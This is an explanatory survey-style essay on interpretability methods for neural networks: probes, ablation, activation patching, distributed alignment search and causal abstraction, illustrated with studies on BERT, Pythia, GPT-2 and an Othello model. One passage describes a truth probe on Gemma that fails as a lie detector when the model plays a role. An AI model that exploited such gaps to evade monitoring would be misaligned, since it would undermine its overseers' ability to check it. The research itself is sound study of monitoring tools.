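Linear probes are a reasonable choice because a neuron also starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so a later neuron could pick up any feature that a linear probe can read. Baker and colleagues therefore treat linear decoding as a test of whether information is in a usable format, which they distinguish from whether the system uses it.

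Hewitt and colleagues also measured how much information a layer adds to an earlier one. They trained one probe on the earlier layer alone and another on both layers together, then subtracted the first score from the second. In the language model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in later layers. Using this method, they found that only the information already available from the word itself faded, while the information the model had derived from context remained.

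Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count how many bits it would take to transmit the labels and the probe that helps predict them. If the probe has to memorise a lot, that is evidence against the claim that the layer makes the feature easy to read.

These measures help separate the layer's contribution from the probe's, but they all concern a probe that the researchers added. The network itself may have no part that extracts the feature in the same way.

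### Features that a network carries but doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They made a version of the training data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe read tense with 82.8% accuracy from one network trained on this version, and with 82.9% accuracy from a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

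Most of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been trained earlier on other text and already reflected tense. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and still about the same whether or not tense could help.

The researchers also used an artificial task that closely resembles the equality circuit. A network received two strings of letters and had to determine whether they began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, after the first letter. A probe could identify the strings containing a *c* with accuracy well above chance, although the *c* was irrelevant to the comparison. Networks with fewer neurons carried less of this information.

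Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether a model uses a feature by removing it. They trained a linear probe on the language model BERT, deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. They then checked how well BERT could still identify words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives some of their results as percentages.

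| Feature | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | BERT's word accuracy | With random directions removed | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

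BERT needed information about parts of speech, but removing information about where phrases start did not hurt its performance, even though a probe could read that information well. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it at an earlier stage. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as damaging. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to identify. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions.

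Many later studies deleted only the one direction that their probe had found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this doesn't work. Suppose a layer stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. If the network uses the second copy, its answers won't change, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need y. If it uses the first copy, its answers will get worse even though the layer still contains y.

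Jiang found this problem in small networks that had to track a sequence of permutations or whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. Deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of their accuracy. Repeated deletion, as in Elazar and colleagues' method, removed 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting as many random directions removed at most 4%. So the networks did depend on information that seemed irrelevant when only one direction was deleted.

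### The forming of a representation and its use

Researchers often justify linear probes by appealing to the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the usual versions are too vague to test. If the claim is only that networks represent *some* features this way, nobody can refute it with a counterexample. They propose that each claim should specify a model, a place in it, a feature and a set of inputs. They also separate two claims that the literature tends to run together:

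- **Formation:** some linear function of the activations predicts the feature with an average error below a stated limit.
- **Use:** a specified change to the activations produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

A linear probe can establish the first claim but not the second. Lee and colleagues call the first the formation of a *representation*, but on Harding's or Yetman's criteria the probe shows only that the information is present in a convenient format.

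Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, measured both how well probes could read a feature and how much the probe's direction affected the model's answer. The study covered six sizes of the language model Pythia, each at eight points in its training, and used simple tasks with a right answer. From the first point, after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, the probes ranked a pair of examples, one of each kind, correctly at least 99% of the time. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and compared the effect on the model's answer with that of equally large pushes in random directions.

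In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage, pushing along the probe's direction had no distinguishable effect. It made the answer worse in four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one. Most of these representations never became causal, although the paper's subtitle says that representations become readable before they become causal. For the three largest models, even the biggest effect in the study was no larger than the measurement noise. Stronger pushes made no difference either.

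This is good evidence that a direction useful for reading a feature may be useless for changing behaviour. The models might still have used the feature through another direction, like the second copy in Jiang's example.

A feature can also be about equally readable in two models but affect their outputs differently. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write stories and trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next, such as a change in the relationship between two characters. The probes did slightly better on Gemma than on OLMo. But pushing a model's activations along the probe's direction changed how often such events occurred in OLMo's stories, while a smaller trial on Gemma found no such change.

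In all four models, the probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each type was. But their advantage over predictors that used the text so far, without the model's activations, was clear only for the very next event. Their success on later events may therefore reflect what can be guessed from the story rather than a plan inside the model.

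### A direction can change what it tracks

A probe's success also depends on the situations researchers train and test it in. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for truth in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions paired with right or wrong answers, and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. The probe worked well on new questions.

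The researchers then began the conversation by telling the model that it was "opposite day" and showing it a few reversed answers. The probe tended to label false answers as true and true ones as false. It seemed to be detecting something like "the answer expected here", which matches the truth in ordinary conversations. So the researchers trained a new probe on both kinds of conversation, which could identify true answers in either.

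Even the improved probe failed in longer conversations. In one, the model played a character who described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claimed to be a god. By the end, the probe classified false answers about chakras as true, although it still classified basic scientific facts correctly. In another, the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, and the probe's readings switched with the side the model was playing. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect on the readings.

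We could say that the state represents truth and the model misrepresented the facts about chakras, or that the state represents what the current character would treat as true and was therefore correct. The second interpretation explains why the probe's readings changed with the role. It also fits the model's answers, which were correct for 78% of the chakra questions without the conversation and for none of them after it. But the researchers tested only a few conversations, and they did not establish that the states they probed affected the model's answers. In either case, a developer using the first probe as a lie detector could not have told from its excellent score on ordinary questions that its readings would change with the role.

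### When a probe fails

A model may be able to use information even if a probe for it does no better than chance, because the probe may be designed for the wrong feature or the wrong format. Elazar and colleagues' claim that the model can't use the information in that case is therefore too strong. In a network trained on the board game Othello, for example, linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62% to 75% of the time, whereas probes for the current player's and the opponent's pieces reached 99%.

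The format matters for numbers too. A probe that reads a number's size along a single line may do badly on a network that places numbers on circles, even if the network adds perfectly. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but Baker and colleagues note that the brain must process them further before a linear probe could identify the object.

A system can use information that no practical probe could read. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an extreme case, *homomorphic encryption*, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The computer might add two encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted sum. Every step depends on the numbers, but someone without the key would see only apparent noise. Trained networks are unlikely to work this way, because it is slow.

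The same paper describes a more ordinary way to miss a feature. A network learned to output two features of its input, one a simple linear function of the input and the other much more complicated. It output both perfectly on new examples. But in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over half of the variation in the activations and the complicated one for only about 5%. The network tended to learn the simple feature first, and there were more ways to encode the complicated one.

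A probe trained to find the complicated feature could still read it, since the network's last step was linear. But researchers who don't know what to look for and start with the largest patterns in the activations could miss it, and testing those patterns by intervention wouldn't reveal it.

One of Jiang's networks seems to have used a feature that linear probes could not read. After repeated deletion, linear probes did no better than chance at reading whether the number of 1s was odd or even, but the network still solved the task. It may have relied on a trace that only a nonlinear probe could find.

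### Probing a component that adds or compares

Suppose an adder receives two numbers, a and b, which the network encodes as distances along two different directions. A linear probe can read a and b from the adder's input, which makes those states good candidates for the vehicles of the operands. But a linear probe can also read a + b from the same input, because the sum is a linear function of the activations. The adder hasn't run yet, so the probe must be doing the addition. Similarly, a linear probe can read whether a is larger than b before any component has compared them.

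Probing is more revealing when the result is not a linear function of the input. In the networks that add on a circle, finding the position of the sum requires multiplying the operands' coordinates, which a linear probe can't do. If linear probes fail to find this position before a block of neurons and succeed after it, the neurons have probably helped compute the sum. The equality gate provides the same kind of evidence when it raises the usable information about a match from zero to one bit. It is therefore better to probe a component's input and output than its output alone.

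Even then, the probe shows only that the component made the result readable, not which states the component read to do so. In the network that added modulo 113, a probe could have identified each operand from a sixth circle, but the rest of the network hardly used that circle.

Researchers can sometimes rule out a candidate by looking at the weights. If the weights leading into a component give zero when multiplied by the probe's direction, moving the state along that direction can't affect the component through those weights. A nonzero result is less decisive, because the component may receive the signal and then cancel it. This happens in the equality network when it adds the activations of the two neurons that compare the shapes, because the sum doesn't indicate which one was active.

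## What does it show if changing a state changes the behaviour?

A probe can show what information a state carries, but not whether the network relies on it. To test that, researchers change the state while the network is running and see what happens to the output. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), this approach became popular in 2020, after Vig and colleagues used it to score neurons and attention heads by their causal importance.

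### Removing, pushing and swapping

Suppose x is an input, z is a state inside the network, and m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer. The *indirect effect* of changing the state is

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here z₁ is the value the state normally takes on this input, and "do" means that the researcher sets the state to z₂ instead. The main methods differ in where z₂ comes from:

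- **Ablation** replaces the state with zero, or with its average over many inputs.
- **Steering** adds a chosen vector to the state.
- **An interchange intervention** replaces the state with the value it takes on another input. Many researchers call this *activation patching*.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the third method with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher records the activation of one component on this text, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the recorded activation in place of the usual one. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

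We learn the most about a state's content from interchange interventions because they allow the most specific predictions. Suppose a network is adding 3 and 5, and we think a certain state stands for the first number. If ablating the state makes the answer wrong, we learn only that the answer depends on it in some way. If steering makes the answer larger, we learn that the state influences the answer's size. But if we replace the state with its value from the problem 4 + 9, we should expect the network to answer exactly 9, because it should now add 4 and 5. If the state stood for the second number, the answer would be 12.

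### A swap in the equality network

The small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand is simple enough for us to carry out a swap on paper. Recall that its first layer has a pair of neurons for the shapes and a pair for the faces. Let s be the total activation of the shape neurons, which is 0 if the shapes match and 1 if they differ, and let f be the same total for the faces. The second layer then has four neurons:

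max(0, s − f), max(0, f − s), s and f.

The output adds the first two, subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, and replaces a negative total with zero:

output = max(0, |s − f| − 0.99(s + f)).

An output of zero means "same" (both pairs match or neither does), and a positive output means "different". The published description of this network gives the last two weights as +0.99, but the example works only with −0.99. With +0.99, the output would be 1.98 when neither pair matches, and the network would wrongly answer "different". The formula for a larger version of the network, in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), *Causal Abstraction*, confirms the minus sign.

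Suppose the input is 1, 0, 0, 0, which stands for a diamond, a square and two frowns. We run the network on this input but replace the activations of the two shape neurons with their values for 0, 0, 0, 0.

| | Input 1, 0, 0, 0 | Input 0, 0, 0, 0 | Input 1, 0, 0, 0 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape neurons | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Face neurons | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Second layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
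| Output | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | Different | Same | Same |

The swap changes the answer from "different" to "same", as it should if the shape neurons stand for whether the shapes match.

Other swaps can rule out other accounts of what these neurons represent. Copying their values from 1, 1, 0, 0 changes the answer to "same", even though the first shape is a diamond in both inputs, so the neurons don't stand only for the first shape. Copying them instead from 0, 1, 0, 0, where the square comes first, changes the activations from 1, 0 to 0, 1, but the answer is still "different". The network therefore doesn't use the information these neurons carry about which shape is the diamond.

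### Causal abstraction

To say that a network matches an algorithm, we first need two mappings. The first, τ, maps the network's states to the algorithm's. In this example, the algorithm is the equality circuit, and τ maps the shape neurons to the output of gate B1, which is 1 if both neurons are at zero and 0 if one is active. The second, ω, translates each intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm, so the swap above becomes "set B1 to 1".

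The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if

τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_ω(i)(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention i that the mapping covers. On the left, we run the network N with the intervention and translate the resulting states. On the right, we translate the input and run the algorithm A with the matching intervention. In the example, both routes end with B1 at 1, B2 at 1 and the answer "same".

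This is a much stronger requirement than giving the same answers. With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 ways to choose one input to run and one to copy the shape neurons' values from, and 4,096 ways if we also choose an input to copy the face neurons' values from. The network passes all these tests because its answer depends only on s and f.

The double swaps also show which operation uses these states. By choosing the two sources, a researcher can give the later layers every combination of matching and differing pairs. The network outputs "same" exactly when both pairs match or neither does, so the later layers compare the two results. A probe can't provide this evidence about which states the operation takes as inputs.

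Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If there are two equally common answers, guessing would score 50%.

### Finding the right directions

A swap can fail because the researcher replaced the wrong part of the activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that computes AND. It receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has two neurons with activations of roughly

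h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b and h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b.

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

To test whether h₁ stands for a and h₂ for b, we run the network on a = 0, b = 1 and replace h₁ with its value from the input where both are 1. If they did, the network would now behave as though both inputs were 1. But h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the total is only 1.54 and the network still outputs "false".

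The network does have separate states for a and b, but they lie along directions that are tilted by 20 degrees from the neurons. If v is a direction of length 1, we can swap only the part of the activations that lies along it:

new state = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

Here h is the state on the current input and h′ is the state on the other input. With v = (0.94, 0.34), the swap turns (−0.34, 0.94) into (0.60, 1.28). The total is now 1.88, so the network answers "true", as the hypothesis predicts.

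*Distributed alignment search* finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm and a layer of the network. The search then learns a rotation of the layer's activation space, gradually adjusting it so that swaps along the rotated directions have the effects the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay fixed.

The researchers tried this on a network they had trained on the equality task, with each object given as a list of random numbers. In the first layer, the search found directions for both intermediate results, and swaps along them matched the algorithm 100% of the time. They also tried many groups of whole neurons, and the best they found reached only 60%. When they assumed instead that the network had a state for the identity of the first object, accuracy never exceeded 55%.

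These scores come from the same swaps that the search used to learn the rotation, so they could partly reflect the flexibility of the search. To test this, the researchers applied the method to untrained networks with random weights. In small ones, the search did no better than chance, which supports the result for the trained network. But accuracy rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input. So in a very large layer, a search may find directions that control the output even though the network never learned the algorithm.

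### A result, or two operands stored together?

Swapping an entire state doesn't always show whether the state represents a result or the operands. Suppose a network is adding 3 and 5, and we replace one of its states with the value that state has when the network adds 2 and 7. The network should answer 9 if the state represents the sum, but also if the state represents both operands and a later component adds them.

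We can try to separate these possibilities by swapping only part of the state. If one part stands for the first operand, copying it from 2 + 7 into 3 + 5 should change the answer from 8 to 7. A state that held only the sum would have no such part.

Geiger and colleagues did this by learning a second rotation within the directions they had already found. In the equality network, they could not split the state for "the first pair matches" into states for the objects. Swaps based on such a split scored about 51%, close to chance. This is good evidence that the state represents only whether the pair matches.

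A second experiment, on a version of the language model BERT, turned out differently. The model decides whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Swapping one state had the effect the algorithm predicted every time, which suggested that the state represented whether one word implies the other. But the researchers could split the state into a part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 98%. The state therefore largely held the two words still to be compared, not the result of comparing them.

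### Is a price between two bounds?

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with billions of weights. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two bounds. The original search requires researchers to choose how many dimensions a state occupies, and trying every number would be slow in such a large model. The new version learns this number too. It gives each rotated dimension a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the new value comes from the other input.

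The study found that Alpaca solves the task by comparing the price with each bound. It stores the results as two yes-or-no states, which a later part of the model combines. One state indicates whether the price is at least the lower bound, and the other whether it is at most the upper bound. Suppose the bounds are $5 and $10 and the price is $7.50, so the right answer is "yes". If we replace the first state with the one from a prompt in which the price is $3, the model should answer "no".

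We can't infer from this that the states stand for the same things in every prompt. A search that uses only certain inputs may find directions that work only for those inputs. Geiger and colleagues warn that this risk grows as search methods become more powerful. They also describe a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues that tested whether such findings help predict what a model will do with new inputs. A new input might, for example, give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, which doesn't affect whether one number lies between two others.

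Huang and colleagues found that locating the states an algorithm requires helped them predict models' behaviour on altered tasks where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, a model answered correctly when it had matched the new input to the algorithm it already used. Evidence of this kind distinguishes a representation of "the price is high enough" from a state that merely responds to familiar prompts. If the state also takes the right value when prices are in lira, we have a reason to attribute the more general content to it.

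### The Othello model

Researchers have also combined probes and interventions to study the model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board, but the model's input never included the board.

The first probes suggested that the model encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear format that distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's.

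The interventions provided evidence that the model uses these states. When researchers changed the state for a square so that a probe read its disc as belonging to the other player, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. As Millière and Buckner explain, this suggests that the model succeeds because its internal states match the board. The altered board conflicts with the list of moves the model received, so the model could not have found the new moves from that list alone.

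Later work cast doubt on whether the model has a single coherent representation of the board. It seems to combine many separate rules, some of which conflict, into a prediction that is usually right. A coherent representation would match the structure of the game everywhere, for example by treating two lists of moves as equivalent if they led to the same position with the same player to move.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Changing one square at a time can show that the model uses a state for that square, but not that the states for all 64 squares fit together. A collection of separate rules could produce a state for each square, which later components could then use when choosing a move. We would then have good reason to say that the model represents squares, but less reason to say that it represents a board. There is also no evidence that it uses these states to play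 out future moves before choosing one.

### Swaps that create a new pathway

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect even if it changes a state that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that simply outputs the number it receives. Given x, its three neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

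Only the third neuron passes the number on. The first carries the number but doesn't influence the output, and the second could influence the output but is always zero.

Suppose the network receives 3, so its state is (3, 0, 3), and we want it to behave as though it had received 5. We use the formula given earlier to swap the part of its state that lies along the direction halfway between the first two neurons' directions. The new state is (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The swap changed the output without changing the third neuron. The difference between the first neuron's values for the two inputs determined the size of the change, and the second neuron turned that change into a different output. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the swapped part stands for the input.

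The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2. They gave the model unfinished sentences that named two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeated one of the names as the person giving something to the other. If John was the giver, the right next word was "Mary". Earlier work had shown that certain attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The block of neurons between these two groups of heads seemed to contribute very little.

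Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries the signal. They then swapped values between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names and measured how much the right name's lead over the wrong one shrank. A reduction of more than 100% means that, on average, the wrong name overtook the right one.

| What they swapped | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
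|---|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the block had a large effect, although swapping the whole block slightly increased the right name's lead. Removing the part of the direction that could not influence the block's output eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed this test. A search for directions in a block of this kind can easily go wrong, because at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activation space do not affect its output.

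In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They also attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The small network shows that it can be hard to say which direction is the illusion. When the input is 3, we can split the state (3, 0, 3) into (1.5, 1.5, 0), which lies along the supposedly illusory direction, and the remainder, (1.5, −1.5, 3). The first part contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the output and the remainder contributes −3 + 3 = 0, so with this split the "illusory" direction accounts for the whole output. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example.

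The case against the direction in GPT-2's block is stronger. To redescribe it as the real pathway, we would have to combine activations from the block with those from the residual stream, which is a different component of the model. Swapping the whole block provides separate evidence that the block contributes little to the behaviour. Researchers who find a promising direction can protect themselves by running both checks, since neither requires them to decide what counts as an illusion.

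### States the network never enters

In normal operation, the second neuron is always at zero and the other two are always equal, so the network would never enter the state (4, 1, 3) by itself. We may learn little about how a network usually works from its behaviour in such a state.

Ablation has this problem too. If we ablate the two shape neurons in the equality network by setting them both to zero, the network behaves as though the shapes match. If we instead set each to its average over all inputs, which is 0.25, then s is 0.5. The output is then 0.005 when the faces match and zero when they differ, so the network behaves as though the shapes differ. These two standard ways of removing the same information have opposite effects on every answer.

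These neurons are zero when the shapes match, so the first ablation is really a swap. The second ablation creates a state that no input produces, and it shows why the mapping τ should cover only states that the network can enter. The rule "equal activations mean that the shapes match" is correct for every input, but it makes the wrong prediction when both activations are 0.25.

Interchange interventions are safer because each value they copy comes from a real input. But if researchers copy only part of a state, the combination may still be new. Distributed alignment search divides activations into a part for each variable of the algorithm and a remainder, which, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, does not affect behaviour. If only this remainder is unusual, the change is harmless. The change is a problem if the new combination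 affects later components in a way that no normal state would.

### When nothing changes

A network may use a state even if changing that state doesn't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found that language models can have backup components that are normally inactive but start working when a researcher removes another component.

Suppose one adder normally produces a network's answer, and a second takes over if the first has no output. Disabling the first adder would leave every answer unchanged, even though the network uses its output whenever nobody interferes. A researcher could reveal that use by disabling the first adder while holding the second at its usual, inactive value.

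Backups are also a problem for Harding's use condition, which depends on whether reducing the information would make the output worse. Here it would not, even though the first adder's state plays the same part in ordinary calculations as it would without a backup. It seems better to ask what the state normally contributes than whether the network could work without it.

### From use to correctness

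With suitable checks, an interchange intervention can show that a network uses a state and which operation takes that state as input. The conclusion still depends on which mappings between network and algorithm the researcher allows. Distributed alignment search considers only rotations, and without some such limit it would be too easy to match networks to algorithms.

Interventions also don't determine when a state is *wrong*. After the swap in the equality network, both shape neurons are at zero although the shapes are a diamond and a square. The experiment shows only that the network then behaves as it normally does when the shapes match. To say that the network misrepresents them as matching, we have to assume that the state is supposed to track the shapes the network is given, and that assumption must come from a theory of content, as it did in the case of the wrong verb.

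## Can every network be matched to every algorithm?

If researchers could choose any mapping between a network and an algorithm, they might be able to match a network that adds numbers to an algorithm that works quite differently. Claims about what a component computes, and any claims about representation based on them, would then mean almost nothing.

### Rocks and walls

Philosophers raised this worry long before anyone applied it to trained networks. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary physical object goes through the states of every simple automaton, and John Searle suggested in 1992 that the wall behind him was running a word processor. Geiger and colleagues point out that such arguments treat each state of a computer as a single unit and put few restrictions on how physical states map to computational ones.

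A device can multiply 3 by 4 by keeping a running total of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. A rock warming in the sun also goes through a series of states. If we let its first temperature stand for 0, its second for 3 and so on up to 12, the rock has multiplied 3 by 4.

David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must match the parts of the computation, and that the match must also hold in circumstances that don't arise. The multiplier has one part for the total and another for the counter. If someone changed the total from 6 to 7 halfway through, the device would go on to 10 and 13. The rock has no separate part for the counter, and warming it by an extra degree would not make it reach 13.

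Causal abstraction includes both of Chalmers's requirements, since it assigns parts of a network to the variables of an algorithm and compares how the two behave under interventions. One might therefore expect it to rule out such trivial matches.

### A theorem about unrestricted mappings

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that these requirements are not enough. Like distributed alignment search, their method converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps the ones assigned to a variable of the algorithm, and converts the result back. But the theorem allows any conversion that pairs each possible state of the layer with exactly one set of coordinates, not only rotations.

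Under five assumptions, every network then matches every algorithm for its task perfectly:

- **Inputs:** we could in principle number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with texts and digital images.
- **No lost information:** different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- **Reachable answers:** every layer has, for each possible answer, some state that would make the network give that answer.
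- **Size:** the network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- **Success:** the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore that real computers round numbers.

The proof constructs the translation in two steps. The first is to choose coordinates that each identify the whole input on their own, which is possible because there are more than enough real numbers to label every input. The coordinate we assign to the first operand of a sum therefore carries information about that operand only because it carries information about the whole input.

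The second step determines what the swaps do. Suppose the network is adding 3 and 5, and we copy the coordinate for the first operand from 4 + 9. This coordinate now identifies the problem 4 + 9, while the spare coordinate still identifies 3 + 5. No input normally produces this combination, so we can pair it with any unused state of the layer. The algorithm's answer should be 4 + 5 = 9, so we choose a state that makes the network answer 9. Another such state is always available, because a small enough change to a state leaves the answer the same. We do this for every combination.

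This construction does not depend on how the network adds. We could equally say that the coordinate stands for the *second* operand, and pair the same combination with a state that makes the network answer 3 + 9 = 12. Both translations would pass every test. Each is in effect a look-up table of the right answers, so it fails Cummins's requirement that the machine, not the interpretation, do the computing.

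### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem establishes that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore searched for three kinds of translation. The simplest used whole neurons, the next used linear maps (essentially rotations), and the most flexible used a second neural network that can run in reverse.

The first experiments used small networks trained on the equality task. With linear maps, the score for the algorithm that compares each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Non-linear maps even scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. Non-linear maps failed only for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, where scores stayed around 50%. The maps were probably not flexible enough, since they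 could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm but not 1.28 million.

The researchers then used the task of choosing between two names, like Mary and John in the GPT-2 experiment. The algorithm's single intermediate variable records the order of the names. Only the two largest of four Pythia language models learned the task. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm to all four models, though less well to the two that hadn't learned the task. The maps also matched it perfectly to untrained versions of all four.

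In a third experiment, the researchers knew which algorithm each network used because they had trained it to use that one. The network received three pairs of objects and had to answer "true" if the middle pair matched and at least one other pair did too. There are two natural ways to do this:

- **AND first:** check whether the first and middle pairs both match, check whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answer "true" if either check succeeds.
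- **OR first:** check whether the first or last pair matches, and answer "true" if this check succeeds and the middle pair matches.

The table gives approximate scores for the layer in which the researchers had trained the network to store its intermediate results.

| Algorithm the network used | Mapping | Score for that algorithm | Score for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND first | Neurons or linear | 100% | 75% |
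| OR first | Neurons or linear | 100% | 65% |
| Either | Non-linear | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The simpler mappings identified the right algorithm, whereas the non-linear ones could hardly tell the two apart.

### Should we allow only linear mappings?

These results seem to favour linear mappings. The reason for preferring linear probes also applies here, since the next layer can directly read whatever a linear map picks out but could not generally read the look-up table in the proof.

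As the largest Pythia model trained, the scores of linear maps also rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formalize the intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Researchers faced the same problem with probes and never agreed on how much flexibility to allow.

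Some networks store information in ways that a linear map cannot separate. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks add together a vector for each symbol. According to Geiger and colleagues, each vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position in the list.

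For example, suppose A lies along one axis and B along another, and that the first, second and third positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The lists then have these codes:

A, B, A → (1.01, 0.1)

A, A, B → (1.1, 0.01)

No direction encodes only the second symbol, so swapping values along a direction can't replace that symbol without affecting the others. Researchers call this an *onion* representation because the positions are like layers of different sizes. If we allowed only linear mappings, we would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate states for the symbols.

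It is less clear whether large language models have such codes. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores an algorithm's variable non-linearly. But Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the claim that models represent *all* features as directions, including circles for the days of the week and a spiral for the periodic table. The two papers use different standards. A circle doesn't fit along one direction, but it fits in a plane, and researchers can use a rotation to pick out that plane and swap it as a whole. For a network that adds on circles, a suitable limit would therefore be linear maps that select planes, not just single directions.

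### A carry that the network doesn't use

Linear mappings can also be too permissive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mapping can combine two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some feature and another that changes the output. If the separation is clear enough, some linear map makes the feature appear to control the output, even if the network never uses the feature that way. The paper proves a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions.

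Their example from arithmetic is carrying. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to 11, so we write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. Suppose one layer of a network contains two numbers:

- *c* is 1 if the sum involves a carry and −1 if it doesn't.
- *t* is the tens digit of the finished answer.

Later layers use t and ignore c. We now translate these numbers into the coordinates

u = c and v = t − c/2.

For 27 + 64 = 91, c is 1 and t is 9, so u is 1 and v is 8.5. We replace u with its value from 18 + 11, which is −1 because that sum has no carry. Translating back gives t = v + u/2 = 8, so the network outputs 81. The network had already included the carry in t, and c has no effect on the answer, yet replacing u gives the result we would expect if the network's carry depended on u.

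We could also have chosen v = t − c. The same swap would then have lowered the answer by 20, as though the network carried a 2.

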